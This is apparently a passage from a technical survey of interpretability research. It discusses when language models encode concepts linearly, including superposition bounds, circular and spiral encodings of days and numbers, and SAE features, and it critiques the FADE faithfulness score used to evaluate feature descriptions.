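A model can form a representation without using it. To test whether a model forms a representation, researchers usually use a linear probe, a classifier that learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the vector produces the corresponding change in the model's output, and testing this requires an intervention. For example, SAEs find single-word detectors even in models with random parameters. A weighted sum can detect the word "dog" in such a model, but the model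 does nothing sensible with that information.

This definition can count every rare concept as linear. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, a probe that outputs "no" for every vector is 99.9% accurate, so it passes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An error measure that gives equal weight to texts with and without the concept avoids this problem, and FADE's Gini coefficient avoids it in a different way.

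Training a probe searches all possible weights for those that best detect the concept, while a description score such as FADE tests only the weights of one existing feature. A concept can therefore meet the definition even if no single SAE feature scores well on it.

### Layers read through weighted sums

Elhage and colleagues gave a mechanical reason to expect linearity, which Garg and colleagues quote. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector it receives and then applies a non-linear function. It can therefore pick out a concept in one step if the previous layer encoded that concept as a direction, whereas a non-linear encoding would take more than one step.

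The concept "exactly one of A and B" cannot be read from a weighted sum of A and B. Suppose the model represents A and B as two perpendicular directions. A text with neither has the coordinates (0, 0), a text with only one has (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a text with both has (1, 1). No straight line separates the texts with exactly one from the others. But two neurons can compute the concept, one that fires when A exceeds B and one that fires when B exceeds A. Their outputs sum to 1 for texts with exactly one and to 0 otherwise, so the concept is linear after one more layer.

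The argument therefore applies to concepts that the next layer needs in finished form. A model with dozens of layers can compute other concepts over several layers. Garg and colleagues add that a layer can compute only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, which is far fewer than the number of concepts the previous layer could store. They conclude that each layer must do more than extract concepts one by one. A related explanation is that networks tend to use information that takes little computation to retrieve, but Lee and colleagues describe this as largely speculative.

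### Fitting many concepts into one vector

An obvious objection to linear encoding is lack of room. A vector with 2,000 entries has space for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, also from Elhage and colleagues, models use many more directions that are only nearly at right angles. The cost is interference, because reading one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present:

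$$\langle b_i, f\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

Garg and colleagues asked how many entries $d$ a vector needs to store $m$ concepts if at most $k$ of them are present at once. For their upper bound, they choose a random direction for each concept and use it both to write and to read that concept. With enough entries, the overlap between any two directions stays below $\epsilon/k$. At most $k$ concepts are present, each at a strength of 1 or less, so the total interference is below $\epsilon$.

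They compare their result with an older one for non-linear reading. In the table, $O$ marks how many entries are enough and $\Omega$ how many are necessary, both up to a constant factor.

| How the concepts are read | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | $O(k\log\frac{m}{k})$ | |
| Weighted sums | $O(k^2\log m)$ | $\Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$ |

Because the number of concepts, $m$, appears only inside a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the number of entries, even with linear reading. The number of concepts present at once, $k$, has a much larger effect on how many entries are needed. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the entries needed for non-linear reading and nearly quadruples them for linear reading. Concept sparsity therefore matters here too, since the scheme only works if each text contains a small share of all concepts.

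The lower bound also holds in the setting that FADE assumes, where each concept is either present or absent and the reader needs only one threshold per concept. Adding a constant to the weighted sum and then applying an increasing activation function reduces the bound by at most a constant factor.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and they can be too demanding to be very informative about real models. With 65,000 concepts and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula in the proof gives about 1,650 entries for a random choice of directions to have at least an even chance of working with three concepts at once. For 50 concepts at once, it gives about 457,000, more than the 65,000 needed to reserve one entry for each concept.

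Typical interference is much milder, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Suppose 50 unrelated concepts are present at strength 1 in a vector with 2,000 entries, again with random directions. The interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/2000} \approx 0.16$. With a threshold of 0.75, about three of the 50 concepts would be missed, and about one vector in fifteen would produce a false alarm for one of the other 64,950 concepts. Real concepts often occur together, which could make the interference add up, but training could also arrange their directions to prevent this.

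Linear encoding is therefore feasible, but non-linear reading would be better if space were the only concern. But non-linear reading takes more computation. The method behind the first row of the table searches for the smallest set of concept strengths that reproduces the vector, which a single layer can't do.

### What training favours

The training objective provides a more positive reason. A language model turns its last vector into probabilities for the next token $y$ with the softmax function,

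$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top \mathrm{unemb}(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top \mathrm{unemb}(y'))}$$

where $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$ is a vector of weights for token $y$. Suppose the text so far is "He is the", and compare "queen" with "king" as the next word. The denominators cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)^\top\left(\mathrm{unemb}(\text{queen}) - \mathrm{unemb}(\text{king})\right)$$

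The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the last vector, so the choice between the two words is linear at this point, whatever the model has learned.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park and colleagues linked three senses of linearity: pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Jiang and colleagues argued in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that softmax and cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong predictions, promote linear structure during training. Both groups found linear directions in Llama 2 for gender, translation and the relation between countries and capitals, but Park and colleagues did not find one for the relation between parts and wholes.

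Lee and colleagues point out that both proofs cover only the last layer, where the formula above applies. Most of the features Puri and colleagues scored come from earlier layers. The proofs also concern choices between next words, whereas "references to trouble" is a property of the text so far and can't be reduced to such a choice.

Experiments don't match the theory well either. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, for example at layer 15 of a 28-layer model in a study of sycophancy, refusal and other behaviours. The non-linear encodings in their survey were most common at the last layer. Nobody has a full explanation for this, so the last-layer proofs can't be used to justify the scores of middle-layer features.

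Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, extend the theory to earlier layers, though in simplified networks. Their example has two concepts, shape and colour. They compute the direction from circles to squares separately for red and blue objects, then measure the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the two directions. If $\alpha = 1$, the direction for shape is the same for both colours.

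In a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions, training ends at

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ is the ratio of the part of the input that mixes shape with colour to the part that depends on shape alone, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the training targets. If either ratio is zero, the final alignment is perfect. With $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, it is only 0.33. Nine hidden layers would raise it to 0.55, because depth helps when the targets separate the concepts better than the inputs do. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ may be far from zero when a network predicts the next token, because many different tokens can follow the same text.

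They also prove that two common types of non-linear function can only preserve or weaken positive alignment. To test this, they removed the non-linear function from one block of Gemma 4, just before the vector they measured. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, but the accuracy of linear probes improved by only about one percentage point on average.

Imperfect alignment can make a feature less accurate on a new kind of text. Yang and colleagues estimate that a probe trained in one context makes errors in another at a rate of about $\Phi(-s\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ measures how well the two classes are separated in the new context. For $s = 2$, the error rate is 2% with perfect alignment ($\alpha = 1$) and 16% with $\alpha = 0.5$. So even if a feature's description is accurate, the feature could detect the concept well in Pile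 sentences but miss it in the texts that an evaluating LLM writes for the clarity score. Similarly, Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose training examples shift the model's vectors in similar directions.

### Word analogies and a board game

The earliest well-known evidence comes from word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" often gives a vector close to "queen", as expected if gender has its own direction. In analogy tests, researchers repeat this arithmetic with many sets of words and check whether the nearest word vector is the expected answer. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% on such tests but scored under 30% on a larger test that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Lee and colleagues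 conclude from this that results depend on which relations a test includes. The vectors were the same, so the 75% overstated how generally the arithmetic works.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later studied a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They tested whether linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors. Probes that distinguished black stones from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's.

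The two versions of the question differ by whose turn it is. A black stone is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. If the model encodes "mine" and "black to move" as two directions, then a stone is black when both are true or neither is. A weighted sum can't compute this, just as it can't compute the opposite, "exactly one of A and B". Encoding "mine" is useful because the rules for legal moves depend on which stones belong to the player about to move.

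The claim that the mover's stones are linearly readable at this layer of this model is specific, and the probes could have failed to confirm it. A sceptic could still object that the researchers changed the concept until it became linear, which is how the weak version of the hypothesis escapes refutation. The choice of concept also matters when scoring descriptions. A feature for the mover's stone on a given square would score badly with the description "a black stone". A reader might wrongly conclude that the model encodes the board non-linearly, when changing the description would fix the score.

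### How often the model has seen a fact

None of these arguments predicts which concepts will be encoded linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looks for a predictor in the training data. It studies 24 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three open models whose training data is available.

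For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map

$$o \approx W s + b$$

from the vector $s$ of the subject ("Miles Davis") in an earlier layer to the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They obtained $W$ and $b$ by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples, which is like replacing a curve with its tangent. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector so that the model should name another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

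The score rose with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Counting only subjects or only objects gave weaker correlations, of 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the subject-object pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether the pairs reached that count early or late in training.

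A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases, but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

The study is correlational, and common facts may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. It also concerns maps between whole vectors for factual relations, so the same thresholds may not apply to a single feature for irony or legal language.

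If they did apply, they would rarely affect FADE's scores on natural text. OLMo-7B was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 occurrences amount to one in every 2 billion tokens. FADE's test sentences contain only about 135 million tokens, so a concept that rare would probably not appear in them. Any concept with enough examples to score would be far above the threshold, so too little exposure during training would not explain a low responsiveness.

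## Concepts that are not encoded as one direction

Most known counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis involve concepts whose values have an order, such as days, years and numbers. The circles and spirals described below come from language models of the kind researchers score with FADE. Another counterexample, in which a network stores tokens by magnitude, comes from a much smaller network of a different type.

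### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for concepts that are not encoded as one direction. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes these vectors formed. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

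Two unrelated concepts plotted against each other also fill a plane, so the researchers needed a test for whether a concept is truly two-dimensional. They call a concept reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. In practice, reducibility is a matter of degree. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a combined measure of how hard the groups are to split.

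Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the calculation.

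### A feature that points at Wednesday

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a feature's activation is the projection onto Wednesday's direction. A day that is $k$ days from Wednesday then has the activation

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}$$

This gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday. A threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from all the other days, and the same threshold works for any other day along that day's own direction.

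The table shows the Gini coefficient for several descriptions of this feature. All days are equally common, and texts that don't name a day have an activation of 0.

| Description | Compared with other days | Compared with texts that name no day |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday to Thursday | 1 | 1 |
| Thursday | 0.50 | 1 |
| Monday to Friday | 1 | 0.20 |
| Saturday or Sunday | 1 | 1 |
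| A day of the week | – | 0.14 |

Three descriptions score 1 in both columns, including "Saturday or Sunday", which benefits from the absolute value in the formula. The whole circle represents the concept "a day of the week", which scores only 0.14 because three days lie above zero and four below. If an SAE feature fired only above 0.8, "Wednesday" would be the only description with a perfect score, but "a day of the week" would still score 0.14.

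Engels and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors also vary in intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone than a circle. A different feature, along the cone's axis, might detect all seven days and score well with the description "a day of the week".

The perfect score for "Wednesday" also gives no information about the order of the days, because it would be the same if the model gave each day its own direction at right angles to the others.

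### How a model adds two days

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The more obvious method would be to rotate around the circle, for example by turning Wednesday two sevenths of a turn to reach Friday.

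They showed this by copying part of the internal vector from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, the model never answered with a month. In more than 60% of cases, it gave the expected number or that number plus 100. Just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, perform most of the addition. Setting these 28 to zero lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

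At the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, the circle appears reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. It appears much earlier at the token that names the starting day. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, because changing the starting day changes the answer however the model does the addition. But Engels and colleagues studied other models, and Feucht and colleagues caution that their finding may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

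The adding neurons would be hard to describe automatically. One of them fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, so it should fire on "six months after July", where the sum is 13 but that number doesn't appear in the text. An explainer would have to do the sums to notice what the activating excerpts have in common. These neurons are also close to the ones Puri and colleagues scored in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

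### Whether anything lies between two days

If the circle were continuous, a point between Wednesday and Thursday would represent a time such as late on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on" moved a day towards the next one and "very early on" moved it towards the previous one.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how much the later layers changed. The later layers changed little near each day and a lot between days, so the models' behaviour changed in seven steps.

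In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times didn't fill the gaps between days. They moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. With "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector stayed in line with one of the days but moved closer to the centre.

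Seven separate states are better for scoring than a continuous ring because a yes-or-no label fits "Wednesday" well. However, the gap between 1 and 0.62 is less clear in web text, where the vectors for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 times the circle's radius. If this scatter is roughly normal and the same in every direction of the plane, about a third of Wednesday vectors would fall below a threshold halfway between 1 and 0.62.

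Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23, and only about one Wednesday in eight would be missed. An SAE's encoder takes the whole vector as input, so it may be able to cancel part of the shift.

### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as $C\,B(a)^\top$, where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model and

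$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each pair after it goes around a circle. One circle and the line together form a spiral like a coiled spring. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit.

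To test the fit, they replaced the model's vector for a number with its approximation on the fitted spiral. For addition in GPT-J, this raised the model's raw score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the spiral. The spiral did worse than the summary for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out something needed for those tasks.

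Features on the spiral can look very different. For example, a feature that points at 7 on the circle with period 10 has an activation of 1 for 7, 17 and 27, and 0.81 for numbers ending in 6 or 8. The description "numbers ending in 7" matches its strongest activations, while "numbers" is far too broad.

A feature could also add up the readings from all four circles in the direction of 37. If the circles are the same size, 37 scores 4, while 27 and 47 each score 3.81. One weighted sum can therefore isolate 37, but a little noise would make it hard to tell 37 from other numbers that end in 7.

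### Tokens stored by magnitude

Each value on a circle or spiral can have its own detector, but this isn't possible when a model encodes values by magnitude. If it stores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 times the same direction, a feature's score for medium always falls between its scores for low and high, whatever its weights. With equal numbers of each, medium examples score above only half of the others, so the description "medium" has an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.

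In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a more elaborate code of this kind. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single memory vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. In the smallest networks, each token enters the memory at a scale that depends on its position.

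Decimal digits work in a similar way. The sequence 3, 7, 2 can be stored as 3.72, but no threshold on that number separates sequences whose middle digit is 7 from the rest, because 0.72 and 9.72 both qualify. If all digits are equally likely, the description "the middle digit is 7" has a Gini coefficient of about 0.06, even though the digit is stored exactly.

Csordás and colleagues tested how the networks stored tokens by editing a network's memory and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The table shows the share of sequences repeated correctly for three ways of editing, each based on a different assumption about how the tokens are encoded.

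| Entries in the memory vector | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Before any editing, every network got at least 95% of sequences correct. The two smallest could be edited only by magnitude, while the largest also encoded each position in its own set of directions. This suggests that networks use linear codes when they have enough capacity.

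The result shows only that training can produce a magnitude code, since the networks are not language models and were tested on random tokens rather than concepts in natural text. Language models have far longer vectors but also far more to store, so the comparison by size doesn't rule out magnitude codes in them.

### Several features on one curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curve. A small, fixed group of features can span the space that contains the curve, with their activations changing together along it. Or many features can each cover one stretch of the curve, which the paper calls tiling. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, with more features per curve than its dimensions require. To represent calendar years, most of the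 SAEs used some features that each fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

This is a kind of feature splitting in which the parts are neighbours on a curve. It makes descriptions ambiguous. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on 1970, at 8 on 1969 and 1971, at 5 on 1968 and 1972, and at 0 on everything else. The descriptions "1970", "1969 to 1971" and "1968 to 1972" all get a perfect Gini coefficient and average precision, because these scores depend only on the order of the activations. "The 1970s", which an explainer might well write, has a Gini coefficient of 0.28 when tested on the years of the twentieth century. Simulation scoring could separate the three descriptions that get perfect scores.

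None of these descriptions shows that the feature belongs to a series, and the other members are hard to find. For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant features for each concept and tried to recover the groups. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not work. Statistics on which features tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. Features on different stretches of a curve may never be active at the same time, so a strong tendency not to fire together can also be a sign that they belong to the same group.

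### Concepts that can be read but not added up

SAEs also assume that the model's vector is the sum of its concepts' directions, each multiplied by the concept's strength. This assumption can fail even if every concept is a single number that can be computed as a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

For example, suppose a model has two directions at right angles, one for size and one for furriness, and represents a bear as (0.6, 0.8). Some later parts of the model read size or furriness, for instance to work out whether an animal fits in a car. Others store facts about bears and read the bear direction itself. All three readings are correct:

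- size: 0.6
- furriness: 0.8
- bear: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

But adding up the three directions, each multiplied by its reading, gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the original vector, because "bear" alone accounts for the whole vector and so do size and furriness together. Halving all three numbers would fix the sum, but then none of them would match the model's readings.

An SAE trained to use few features would probably represent the bear with one feature and leave the other two at zero. The description "bear" would score well, but "large animals" would score badly as a description of the size feature, because that feature doesn't fire on bears even though the model can read their size from the same vector. The arithmetic is the same as in feature absorption, but here the bear has no direction separate from the directions of its attributes.

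In this example, a part of the model that stores facts about bears treats one combination of size and furriness as a unit, and describing it only through those attributes would hide this. One could still object that size and furriness are the only real concepts and "bear" is just a name for the combination, since the model couldn't represent a small, hairless bear as a bear with different attributes. With 50 attributes instead of two, there would be room for 1,000 animals whose directions barely overlap, so the model could easily tell them apart. The example is hypothetical, and how often real models work this way is an open question.

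### Whether most concepts are linear enough

Researchers who use linear methods can reply that these exceptions rarely matter in practice. A circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues themselves call it linear in that sense. They also found few other multi-dimensional concepts that they could interpret, but they don't know whether such concepts are rare, have more than two dimensions, or escaped their method. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 11 papers give examples of linear encoding and 6 give counterexamples. These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because many researchers use only linear methods and don't look for alternatives.

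How well a direction works also depends on the concept. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for the behaviours where steering is unreliable. That is plausible, but poorly chosen examples could produce the same pattern.

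The reply that concepts are "linear enough" can also make the hypothesis harder to test. Defenders can exclude days of the week from the weak version, and they have already widened "direction" to include planes. According to Engels and colleagues, an earlier version of their paper helped researchers agree to separate the claim that each concept has only one dimension from the claim that the model's vector is a sparse sum of concepts. The circles they found contradict only the first claim.

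Widening a hypothesis in response to evidence is reasonable if the new version still rules something out. For the circle of days, this depends on what the weighted sum has to predict:

- Whether the day is Wednesday: a weighted sum and a threshold are enough.
- The day's two coordinates on the circle: two weighted sums give them exactly.
- The day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday: no weighted sum of the two coordinates works. The best one explains 66% of the variance and puts Sunday at 5.0, below Friday at 5.8.

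The same circle therefore supports two claims about linear encoding and refutes a third. Lee and colleagues require the exact concept to be named in advance, which prevents a defender of linear encoding from switching between these claims after seeing the result.

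## Testing whether a feature changes what the model writes

Clarity, responsiveness and purity can't show whether a feature influences what the model writes. Suppose two features both fire on legal text and nowhere else, but later layers use only the first, which makes words like "plaintiff" more likely. The description "legal text" gets perfect scores on all three measures for both features. To find out which feature the model uses, a researcher has to change each one and see what happens to the output.

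Anyone who wants to edit a model needs to know how a feature affects the output, as well as what activates it. Even if a description correctly identifies what activates a feature, changing that feature will not change the model's behaviour if later layers do not use it.

### Why a feature should have an effect

Every feature has an output direction. For a neuron, it is the set of weights with which the layer adds the neuron's activation to the model's internal vector. For an SAE feature, it is the feature's column in the decoder. If a researcher raises the activation by $\delta$, the internal vector changes by $\delta v$, where $v$ is the output direction. A later neuron that reads the vector with weights $w$ then receives an additional input of

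$$\delta\,\langle w, v\rangle$$

If $\delta$ is 10 and $\langle w, v\rangle$ is 0.3, the later neuron's input rises by 3. If $w$ and $v$ are at right angles, the input doesn't change. Later layers contain many thousands of neurons, so a large enough change to almost any feature will affect some of them, and probably the output too.

The causality assumption also requires that changing the feature makes the model write more about the concept in the description. The model's structure does not guarantee this.

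### FADE's steering test

The test has four steps:

1. Draw 50 texts at random from the natural dataset.
2. Have the subject model continue each text for 30 tokens, once for each of seven modification factors: −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50.
3. Have the evaluating LLM rate how strongly each continuation expresses the concept. It rates only the continuation, so a concept in the opening text doesn't count.
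4. For each factor, calculate the share of continuations that contain the concept.

The test requires 350 continuations per feature, so Puri and colleagues run it only on features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. They include negative factors for neurons that encode a concept negatively.

For a neuron, the factor multiplies the neuron's activation on each token. Most SAE features are at zero on most tokens, where multiplying would change nothing. For SAE features, the factor therefore multiplies the feature's highest activation in the natural dataset, and the feature is set to the result.

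For example, suppose a neuron and an SAE feature both have a maximum activation of 5. On an ordinary token, the neuron is at 0.05 and the SAE feature is at 0.

| Factor | Neuron | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 250 |

A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged but sets the SAE feature to its natural maximum. A factor of 50 raises the neuron to only half of its maximum, but raises the SAE feature to 50 times its maximum. The test can therefore raise SAE features much further than neurons, relative to their maximums.

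### The faithfulness score

Let $R$ be the list of shares, one for each factor, and $R_0$ the share when the factor is 0. The score is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(R) = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

The numerator is the largest increase over the baseline with any factor. The denominator is the largest increase possible, so a score of 1 means that some factor put the concept into every continuation. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations at baseline and 30% with the best factor, the score is (0.30 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.29. A concept that appears in half of the continuations at baseline needs to rise by only 14 percentage points, to 64%, for the same score.

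The baseline is the model with the feature switched off, not the unmodified model, so if a neuron normally raises a concept's share of the output from 2% to 10%, that increase counts towards its score. A neuron that suppresses a rare concept is harder to detect, which Puri and colleagues list as a limitation.

The paper doesn't specify how a rating of 1, for partial expression, counts toward the shares. Suppose steering produces 10 continuations rated 2, 10 rated 1 and 30 rated 0, and the baseline is 2%. The score is 0.18 if a 1 counts as absent, 0.23 if the test drops those continuations and 0.39 if a 1 counts as present.

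The test also doesn't check whether the continuations are grammatical or make sense. With an extreme factor, a model might repeat "trouble, trouble, trouble" for 30 tokens. If the evaluating LLM rated this as clearly containing the concept "trouble", the feature would get a high score even though the model was no longer writing coherent text.

### How chance raises the score

Taking the best factor inflates the score through chance variation. Suppose steering has no effect and 2% of continuations contain the concept at every factor. Factor 0 provides the baseline, and the other six factors give six sets of 50 continuations. Each set contains one example on average, but the best of the six contains an average of about 2.35, or 4.7%. With a baseline of exactly 2%, this gives a score of 0.028. Chance variation in the baseline raises the average score slightly, to about 0.03.

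The noise is smaller for rarer concepts:

| True share of continuations with the concept | Average score if steering has no effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.015 |
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 2% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.05 |

These figures assume that all continuations are independent. But the test uses the same 50 opening texts for every factor, so the shares probably rise and fall together, which reduces the noise. If the model always picked the most likely next token, a feature with no effect would produce seven identical sets of continuations and score exactly 0.

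One remedy would be to choose the best factor on half of the texts and measure the increase on the other half. Another would be to steer an unrelated feature and rate the resulting continuations for the same concept. This control score would show how much of the original score is due to chance or damaged text.

### Faithfulness of neurons and SAE features

Puri and colleagues report faithfulness in several comparisons, each varying one part of the procedure. All the SAE results are from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b. They are for the SAE with 16,000 features unless the table gives a size.

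| Comparison | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 3, 12, 20 and 25 | Neurons | 0.009, 0.016, 0.011, 0.025 |
| Activations shown as highlights or as numbers | Neurons | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Activations shown as highlights or as numbers | SAE | 0.16, 0.17 |
| 5, 15 or 50 excerpts for the explainer | Neurons | 0.01 for all three |
| 5, 15 or 50 excerpts for the explainer | SAE | 0.17, 0.18, 0.17 |
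| SAE size, 16,000 or 65,000, authors' descriptions | SAE | 0.17, 0.15 |
| SAE size, 16,000 or 65,000, Neuronpedia's descriptions | SAE | 0.17, 0.13 |
| 0 to 20 worked examples in the explainer's prompt | SAE | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| Six different explainers | SAE | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Authors' method and Neuronpedia, in the comparison with simpler methods | SAE | 0.21, 0.21 |

The neuron averages are all below 0.03, the score that chance alone could produce for a concept with a true share of 2%, so the neurons may have no effect. But if most of the concepts are much rarer than that, even an average of 0.01 could reflect a small real effect. The averages differ too little between layers to show that neurons have more influence in some layers than in others.

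The SAE averages are too high to be due to chance. With a baseline of 2%, a score of 0.17 means that the concept appears in about 19% of continuations (nine or ten out of 50) under the best factor. But an average of 0.17 could mean that every feature has a modest effect, or that one feature in six has a perfect score and the rest have no effect.

The test can change SAE features much more than neurons, so its results don't yet show that SAE features have more influence on the output. A fair comparison would change both kinds of feature until they shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

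Small differences between SAE settings are also hard to interpret. Apparently the same set of descriptions scores 0.16 in the comparison of highlights and numbers, 0.17 in the comparison of SAE sizes, 0.18 in the comparison of excerpt counts and 0.21 in the comparison with simpler methods. Its clarity, responsiveness and purity scores are identical in all four. The score for Neuronpedia's descriptions of the smaller SAE also rises from 0.17 to 0.21 between two of the comparisons. Since both sets' scores rise by the same amount, a difference in procedure seems more likely than chance, but the paper doesn't mention one.

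The paper also doesn't explain how features that never reached the steering test enter the averages. If they count as 0, low clarity lowers average faithfulness. For example, suppose tested features average 0.30 in both SAEs, but 57% of features qualify in the smaller SAE and only 50% in the larger one. The overall averages would be 0.17 and 0.15, like those for the authors' descriptions, even though steering worked equally well in both. If untested features are left out instead, the two averages cover different selections of features.

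Boggust and colleagues also used the faithfulness score to compare their pattern language with ordinary descriptions, but they do not report a significant advantage on it.

### Swapping activations between two texts

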